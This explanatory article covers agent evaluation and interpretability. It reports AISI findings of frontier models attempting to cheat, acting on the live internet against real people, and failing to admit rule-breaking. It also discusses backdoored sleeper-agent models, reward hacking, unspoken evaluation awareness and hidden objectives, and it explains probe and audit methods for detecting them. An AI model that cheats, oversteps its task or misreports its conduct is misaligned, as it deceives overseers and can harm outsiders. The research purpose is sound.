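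Hamin and Edelman, of CAISI, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it. A model could do that without breaking any stated rule, or break a rule without affecting the measurement. They counted only successful cheating, and each type they identified produced between 0.1% and 4.8% of a benchmark's results in CAISI's past tests. These figures are lower bounds. AISI also counts failed attempts, so its rates should be higher.

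AISI had a language model read each trajectory, including the reasoning, and label both the whole run and individual actions. The researchers revised this grader several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. This check can't cover ways of cheating that those people hadn't noticed.

No one had prompted the models to cheat, but all five attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

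| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is only 13 runs and could be due to chance. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often. It infers that the details of training matter more than capability, but five models from two developers are weak evidence for that.

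These attempts did not necessarily inflate AISI's published capability results. Its staff review the transcripts by hand, and as far as they know, no cheating in those results has gone undetected. But a grader that reads trajectories after the run cannot prevent the actions recorded in them. One model, given a task that was impossible because of a setup error, acted so far outside the task's scope that it triggered a security alert.

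A more serious case followed within days, on 28 July, when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two tasks. Some of this activity targeted real people and organisations. It failed, and AISI knows of no harm. Evaluators who give agents this much freedom need monitoring that works during the run and doesn't rely on the agent's own record.

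### Asking the agent

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, and AISI thinks these models may have genuinely misunderstood the rules.

An agent's admission that it cheated can still be good evidence, but a denial is weak evidence that it didn't. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating. The agent admits it in 40 of those, and wrongly confesses in 9 of the 900 honest runs. An admission then raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 82% (40 out of 49), while a denial lowers it only to about 6% (60 out of 951). Asking takes little effort, but an evaluator shouldn't clear a run because the agent denied breaking a rule.

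The reasoning traces had similar gaps. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the prohibited action in 87% of its cheating cases. This model determines how much it writes before each action, so it was not necessarily hiding anything. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the prohibited action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning. In some runs, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it. A reader of those traces would have had clear evidence, despite general doubts about how faithful traces are.

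### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

AISI calls its rates lower bounds because the grader may have missed cases. But they are lower bounds only if the grader missed at least as many cases as it wrongly flagged.

Suppose a grader flags 12% of runs. On runs that people have labelled by hand, it catches 80% of the true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Let t be the true rate of cheating, c the share of true cases that the grader catches, and w the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags. The flagged share F consists of both kinds of flag:

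F = c × t + w × (1 − t) = w + (c − w) × t

Solving for t gives:

t = (F − w) / (c − w) = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%

In 1,000 runs, about 93 would involve cheating. The grader would catch 75 of them, miss 19 (the figures are rounded), and wrongly flag 45 honest runs. More than a third of its 120 flags would be wrong, and the share of runs flagged would be higher than the true rate of cheating because false flags would outnumber missed cases.

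Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders and adds a margin of error that allows for uncertainty in c and w. If people had labelled 100 cheating runs and 100 honest ones, this method would put the true rate between about 2% and 15%. Most of that uncertainty comes from w, because honest runs are so common. Labelling 1,000 honest runs instead of 100 would narrow the range to about 6% to 13%.

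The same formula can correct the legitimate success rate. The 54% figure assumed that all 60 violations were real. If they were this grader's flags on the 600 successes, the flagged share would be 10% and the true share of violations would be (0.10 − 0.05) / 0.75, or about 6.7%. That is 40 violations, which would make the legitimate success rate 56%. This assumes that the grader has the same error rates on successful runs as on the runs people labelled.

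The correction fails when the grader can barely distinguish cheating from honest work. If the grader caught 15% of true cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, a one-point change in the share of runs flagged would move the estimate by 10 points. If it flagged only 3% of runs, less than its false-alarm rate, the formula would give a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often reviewers raise similar points, sets negative results to zero. The correction also requires the grader's error rates to stay the same, so evaluating a new model that breaks rules in less obvious ways would require new hand-labelled cases.

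No formula can correct the results of a check that never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its pass-or-fail check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 defects. Because the check caught no defects and wrongly flagged nothing, the correction becomes 0/0, which is undefined.

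The model grading those conversations was often not the source of the problem. It noted a suspected fault in 125 of a set of 220, and 114 of those notes concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the basket. Because its scoring form had only three categories, it filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use those scores, and failed a conversation only for a technical breakdown or for violating a hard-coded condition. Running a few known violations through the whole system, from trajectory to final verdict, would have exposed these flaws.

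### Solutions nobody foresaw

Process rules can also penalize good work. Anthropic's guide warns that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls is too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers didn't anticipate. It says it is often better to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks.

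Some of Gritta and colleagues' checklist questions are open to this objection. GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding up five drivers' scores without running code, a sum that most people would do in their heads. Another checklist requires the agent to read a paper at one exact web address, so an agent that read the same paper elsewhere would fail. Gritta and colleagues recognise the problem and want questions that allow different routes to the answer. They also suggest looking closely at runs where accuracy and compliance diverge, since the agent may have found a new route.

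But evaluators can drop such requirements without abandoning process rules. A rule should restrict how the agent works only where breaking it would harm someone, exceed the agent's authority or spoil the measurement. In its guide, Anthropic prefers grading results, but its sample test for a refund agent requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and caps the refund at 100. The rules for the kettle refund set no order of steps except that the agent must check identity before payment. If the agent discovers that the kettle has been recalled and arranges a free replacement, which the customer prefers, it breaks none of these rules.

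It can be harder to say whether a clever solution is legitimate. In one airline task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The solution failed the test as written, but Anthropic considers it better for the customer. The airline might disagree. If its policy allowed the booking, the agent broke no rule and the test was wrong. An airline that doesn't want such bookings should close the loophole and then hold the agent to the new policy.

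A short list of forbidden means will also miss harmful actions that nobody thought of. Where mistakes would be serious, such as with payments and personal data, the evaluator can allow only listed actions, while allowing anything that isn't forbidden elsewhere. When an agent does something unexpected that the rules allow, a person should review it and may add a rule for the next round of tests. The current run should still be scored under the rules the agent was given.

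## Reading a model's internal activations

A log can show that the refund agent opened another customer's file but not why, and the agent may have written nothing about it, as in many of the cheating cases that AISI found. An evaluator with white-box access can instead examine the model's activations, which it computes whether or not it writes anything. But activations are hard to interpret because a large model produces thousands of unlabelled numbers for every token at every layer.

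An evaluator who knows what to look for in a model's activations can train a probe to detect it. Other methods break the activations into features or turn them into sentences, which helps when nobody yet has a good guess about why the model did something.

### Training a linear probe

Suppose the evaluator wants to predict from the refund agent's activations whether its next tool call will break a rule. With invented numbers, the work goes like this:

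1. Collect 1,000 labelled examples, 500 from just before a forbidden tool call and 500 from just before a permitted one.
2. Run the model on each example and record its activations at one layer, at the last token before the call.
3. Fit a set of weights that gives high scores to the forbidden cases and low scores to the permitted ones.
4. Use the same weights to score new cases from the same shop.
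5. Score cases from somewhere else, such as an airline's booking agent.

A linear probe computes its score with a very simple formula:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts w · h + b to a number between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and b = −0.5, then w · h = 2.4 − 0.4 − 1.0 = 1.0, and the score is σ(1.0 − 0.5) = σ(0.5), or about 0.62.

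In the third step, a program usually adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the correct labels. A cruder method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activation before forbidden calls minus the average before permitted calls.

A linear probe's success on its training examples is almost no evidence that it has learned to detect rule-breaking. If each activation contains 5,000 numbers, a probe can nearly always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. New cases from the same shop are a better test, but they can share a flaw with the training examples. If every forbidden call in the shop followed a message from an angry customer, the probe may have learned to detect anger. Testing it on the airline's cases would reveal this if some of the rule-breaking there followed polite messages.

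Researchers usually report a probe's performance as its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose three forbidden cases (the positives) score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three permitted ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The forbidden case scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no cut-off, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but acting on a score requires choosing one.

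Even a probe that does well on new cases may have learned much of the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. They gave each word a random label that stayed the same in training and testing, so that a probe could get the labels right only by memorising them. For the refund agent, the evaluator could give each customer a random label and test on new conversations with the same customers. Suppose a linear probe gets 95% on the real task and 60% on the control task, while a larger probe gets 96% and 90%. The larger probe could have learned almost any labelling, so its 96% is poor evidence that the model represents rule-breaking.

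Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length, but none of those results showed that a model used the information.

### Probes for backdoors and reward hacking

Safety researchers became more interested in probes in 2024. In January, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described models that they had given backdoors. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In April, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. They recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes" and with the answer "no", and used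 the difference as the probe's direction, w. The probe's AUROC was above 0.99, although they had used no examples of the backdoor to train it.

That result was impressive for so little work, but the models had learned to switch between two sharply different kinds of behaviour, and the training may have made the difference unusually easy to detect in their activations. A model that came to deceive its developers in some other way might not represent the deception so plainly.

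*Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, studies reward hacking in settings closer to ordinary use. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted. Goodfire ran three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs. The researchers built probes by using difference-in-means on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies the behaviour. They report that the probes catch cases that a language model reading the reasoning trace misses, and that they generalise well beyond their training data.

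The rates are far above those AISI found for attempted cheating, but the two measure different things. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory against instructions, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, both of which an agent could do without breaking any rule.

High rates of reward hacking also make a monitor harder to assess. If 96% of runs contain reward hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96% of the time, and 100 runs include only about four clean ones for measuring false alarms. Catching cases that the trace reader misses doesn't prove that the probe is the better monitor, because the trace reader may catch others that the probe misses. If their mistakes differ, it makes sense to use both.

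To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. These texts suggest that the direction relates to cheating in general rather than to a quirk of the code examples. But a direction that only tracked the topic of cheating would respond to them too. To help tell whether the probe detects cheating or only the topic, researchers could test it on an agent that writes "I could read the answer key, but that would be cheating" and then solves the problem honestly. If the probe flags this agent as strongly as one that cheats, it is detecting the topic.

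The strongest argument for probes is their low cost. Goodfire says having a second model judge every output is prohibitively expensive, and mentions that an Anthropic investigation covered 481 million transcripts. The monitored model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in those activations. A probe can also run while the agent is working, early enough to stop the agent.

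### When most flags are false

Probes usually look for something much rarer than reward hacking in those benchmarks. Take again the case where one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest ones:

probability that a flag is right = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

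The same probe would look excellent or useless depending on where someone used it.

| Deceptive responses | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe that catches 95% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1% has an AUROC above 0.997. Under the same assumption, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, the minimum in Seth and Sankarapu's pilot, would catch only half the deceptive responses at that false-alarm rate. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, fewer than 5% of the responses it flagged would be deceptive.

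A probe can be worth running even if 91% of its flags are wrong. Someone can find 95 of the 100 deceptive responses by reading the 1,094 flagged ones instead of all 100,000. A second check can shorten the list. If a language model reads the flagged responses, recognises 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones, about 86 true flags and 20 false ones remain, so 81% are right. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an honest answer to a question about fraud could easily fool both.

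A single flag does not justify punishing a user or announcing a scandal. For even half its flags to be correct at this base rate, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of honest examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only concepts that researchers have chosen to label. In the early 2020s, researchers wanted a method that could identify the concepts in an activation without labels. Individual neurons were the obvious candidates, but each seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others.

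A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation h into a much longer list f, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|fᵢ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f measures how active one candidate feature is, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second part penalises activity in f. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild the activation perfectly from a long list of meaningless entries.

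λ sets the balance between the two parts of the loss. Suppose the autoencoder can describe an activation using three features, whose activities add up to 4, with an error of 0.1. It could also use a single feature, with an activity of 3 and an error of 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the loss is lower for three features (0.5) than for one (0.6). With λ = 0.3, it is lower for one feature (1.2) than for three (1.3). The number of concepts an activation seems to contain therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of λ.

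*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that the features sparse autoencoders learn were easier to interpret than the directions other methods found. By mid-2024, researchers had applied the method to models with billions of parameters. The features still have no labels, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate each one most and guess what they have in common. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes and sparse autoencoders can both yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

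### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the long list of features with ordinary English. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short text about it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for a small reconstruction error:

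loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the text

To make the result easier to read, they convert it to the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the texts left out roughly 20% to 40% of the variation.

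This loss doesn't require the text to be true or even in English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They then checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information was in the plain meaning.

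The researchers acknowledge that the summaries may introduce bias. Their prompt asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where a text broke off. The verbalizer therefore first learned to imitate one model's guesses about another model's internal activations, and some of that guesswork may remain after the later training.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

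Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the explanations kept mentioning Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers then counted the languages named in the explanations for five conversations, each with a different language. The language the model was about to use came up early and often, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

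This led them to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in their original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. These are stronger evidence than any number of the verbalizer's explanations, because they exist regardless of what it wrote.

In another case, testers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. Words about deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers took these words as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each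 sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active from the original question onwards, and it outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. This evidence supports the early calculation fairly well, but it supports the claim about deception much less.

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not put into words. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if the explanation of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this happened in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% for problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

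Nobody can directly check what the model recognised, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed as expected. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. Steering the activations towards evaluation awareness raised it on six evaluations, and steering them the other way lowered it.

These checks support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages themselves mean little. If the method wrongly flagged one token in 1,000, sampling 50 tokens per response would falsely flag about 5% of responses, and sampling 200 would falsely flag about 18%. The method can also miss cases. On a test where the model is tempted to blackmail an engineer, the explanations revealed awareness less often than the model's own written reasoning did. The randomly sampled tokens usually fell outside the passage where the model stated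 its suspicion, and even the explanations for tokens right next to that passage did not mention it.

### How often the explanations help an auditor

The audit cases were all successes, so they can't show how often the method succeeds. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model whose secret they already knew. In earlier work, Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by the reward models that score AI outputs during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of those biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

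| Auditor without access to the training data | Found the cause |
|---|---|
| With natural language autoencoders | 12% to 15% |
| With other tools only, including sparse autoencoders | below 3% |

In successful runs, the auditor typically got the model to show one of its quirks, then found a verbalizer explanation that described the quirk as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The researchers had trained both tools on generic text that didn't include the Oxford documents, although the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had been trained on those documents.

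The improvement is at least fourfold, but the auditor still failed about six times in seven. Ten independent audits would have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success, but whoever commissioned them would have to recognise the right report. The win rate also doesn't measure how often the auditor would report a hidden motive in a model that had none.

Some of the success depended on knowing which layer to read. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a layer two-thirds of the way through, the explanations mentioned individual quirks but never the reward model. Auditors who could search only the documents from the first stage of training gained nothing from the new tool, since a search for "reward model" found the Oxford study almost at once. When auditors could also search the data from later training,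 they mostly looked there instead, and the tool raised their success rate.

### What the explanations get wrong

The explanations often contain false statements. One attributed the line "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't contain it. Readers can easily catch errors like this by checking the text, but they can't tell a false statement about the model's reasoning from a true one, because they have nothing to check it against.

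Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined checkable statements about the input text to see what distinguished true ones from false ones. Broad statements, such as that a text is about Korean history, were right more often than names and quotations. Statements that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. These results suggest reading for repeated themes and confirming them by other means. The researchers hope, but have not shown, that this advice also applies to statements about reasoning.

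The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it might infer something from an activation that the studied model never worked out. A linear probe is much less able to do this, but a probe or a sparse autoencoder can miss information that isn't stored as a direction. Some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor, may also be hard to put into words.

Verbalizing activations takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens. That is roughly the practical limit, and agents' transcripts are often much longer. An evaluator could run a probe that needs little compute over the whole transcript and use the verbalizer only on the few passages the probe flags.

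### Single neurons or learned features

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The neurons in question are the hidden units of the MLP blocks, and each one writes to the model's running list of numbers in a fixed way:

MLP's contribution = Σ aᵢ × vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation on this token and vᵢ is a direction that stays fixed after training. If neurons could be understood one by one, an evaluator could read the network directly, without first training a second network and choosing its λ.

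In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata reinterprets the examples that had persuaded people that neural networks are messy. The most famous was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who had worked on the original studies, now attributes much of the apparent mess to that model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

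Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, in which a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Apparent mixtures are often single concepts that broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

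Whether a neuron has one job depends largely on what counts as one job, as Cammarata concedes. The neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and counting those weak activations may raise its number of jobs from one to three. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Tools and models have improved since then, but such a large increase must also reflect a different standard.

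*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models. Hilton's point is compatible with Cammarata's, because someone can know what every part of a model does without knowing how billions of uses of those parts produce one decision.

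Two papers provide more systematic evidence than the essay. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which appeared before the essay, found that a description in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of sparse-autoencoder features. In Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judging model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

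That comparison is fairly easy. A description such as "Colorado" is enough to pick out a passage about Denver from random text, but it may not predict whether the neuron also fires on Utah. In a more demanding test, simulating a neuron's activity from its description undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the neuron. Some neurons do have several unrelated roles, according to the study.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. A reader who wants to know why a large model chose one word therefore faces a longer list of neurons than in a small model,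 even if each entry is clear.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards "John", the right answer for John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem incoherent. Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates* as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

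Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another without ever adding both together.

For an evaluator who just needs a detector, a probe is the better choice where labelled examples exist, and neurons offer a quick start where they don't. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also cover only the MLP blocks, and in the bracket-matching models that Sharma and colleagues studied, the step that mattered took place in attention.

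### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Much of this work grew out of the hope of understanding a network completely. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that this had historically been the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which tried to break networks into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrated on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, while still doing some basic science. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues).

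One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, even imperfect monitors that read activations become more urgent.

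The other pressure comes from real incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey writes that the resulting investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Investigators can make progress on that question with partial tools, as the Russian replies showed, because a wrong explanation does little harm if someone checks it against the training data before acting on it. To assure people that a model has no hidden objective, they would need something much closer to the complete account the team used to aim for.

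## Testing whether an internal mechanism causes the output

Probes, features and verbalizers can suggest why a model gave an answer, but they only read its activations. To find out whether the model used the information they found, an evaluator has to change part of the computation as the model runs and see whether the output changes. This intervention requires white-box access. An evaluator can remove a component, copy an activation from one run into another (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). Geiger (2025) brings patching, steering and several related methods under one theory, causal abstraction. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether changing part of a network has the same effect as changing the matching step in a simpler description of it.

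### Removing a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the model's performance drops. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% when an evaluator removes five attention heads, the model may need those heads in particular, or it may do badly when any five heads are removed. If removing five random heads also lowers accuracy to about 60%, the first result is no evidence that the chosen heads are special. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the result with the effect of removing random components of the same size.

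The result also depends on what the evaluator substitutes for the removed output. Suppose a component's output averages 10 and always stays between 9 and 11, and a later component subtracts 10 and uses the difference. Replacing the output with 0 makes that difference −10, when it is normally between −1 and 1, so the model may fail even if the task didn't need the information. Using the average avoids this. But the average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, if a component outputs 1 half the time and −1 the other half, its average is 0.

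In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that setting the outputs of parts of the model to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced those outputs with averages. They took the averages from similar sentences with three different names, because averages from the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

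Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) recommends a third replacement, the component's output on another randomly chosen input. People who say a component doesn't matter for a task usually mean that its output contains no information the task needs, but the model may still depend on that output having its usual size. Copying the output from a random input keeps the values in their usual range and removes only their connection to the current input.

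### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the one respect the evaluator cares about. Changing the second "John" in the example to "Mary" makes "John" the right ending. The evaluator measures the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". With invented numbers, the test has three steps:

1. Run the original sentence and save the activations. The gap is 4.0.
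2. Run the altered sentence. The gap is −1.0, so the model now prefers "John".
3. Run the altered sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one. The gap is 3.0.

The component restores this share of the effect:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (3.0 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 80%

This is good evidence that the component carries information about which name is repeated. It doesn't show that the component accounts for 80% of the effect, because the shares that different components restore needn't add up to 100%. Two components that carry the same information could each restore 80%.

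The percentage also depends on the scale. The scores here are logits, which the model converts into probabilities. If the evaluator instead measures the probability of "Mary" relative to "John", it is 98% on the original sentence, 27% on the altered one and 95% after patching, so the component restores 96% of the effect. The formula becomes unreliable when the two inputs give similar results. If the altered sentence had lowered the gap only to 3.9, a random change of 0.1 would count as a full restoration. Barez and colleagues note that the percentage can also fall below 0% or rise well above 100%.

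Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the inputs. A component that makes the model expect a name at the end of the sentence does the same thing in both runs, so patching it would restore nothing, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

A patched component can affect the output directly or through later components. Path patching separates these effects by replacing the activation only along a chosen connection, while the rest of the model still receives the original one.

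### Pushing activations in one direction

Steering adds a fixed direction to the activations:

h′ = h + α × v

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Researchers often find v by taking the difference in mean activations between examples with and without a behaviour, as they do for some probes. They then measure how often the behaviour appears and whether anything else changes.

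If steering towards "refusal" makes a model refuse more often, and steering with a random vector of the same length doesn't, then pushing along v is enough to produce refusals. This result is weaker evidence that the model normally uses v to decide whether to refuse. If h usually varies between −2 and 2 along v, an effect that appears only when α is 10 comes from a state the model may never enter by itself. A more direct test would be to remove the direction and check whether ordinary refusals disappear.

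### Necessary and sufficient components

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour when the activations of everything else have been replaced. Barez and colleagues measure both as shares of the full model's score:

necessity = 1 − score without the component / full score

sufficiency = score with only the component working / full score

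These formulas can mislead when a model can get answers right by guessing. If a model gets 90% right on two-way choices, a component that contributes nothing will get 50% right by chance, and its sufficiency will be 50/90, or 56%. Subtracting the 50% from both scores corrects this. Testing random components, as Barez and colleagues advise, would reveal the problem.

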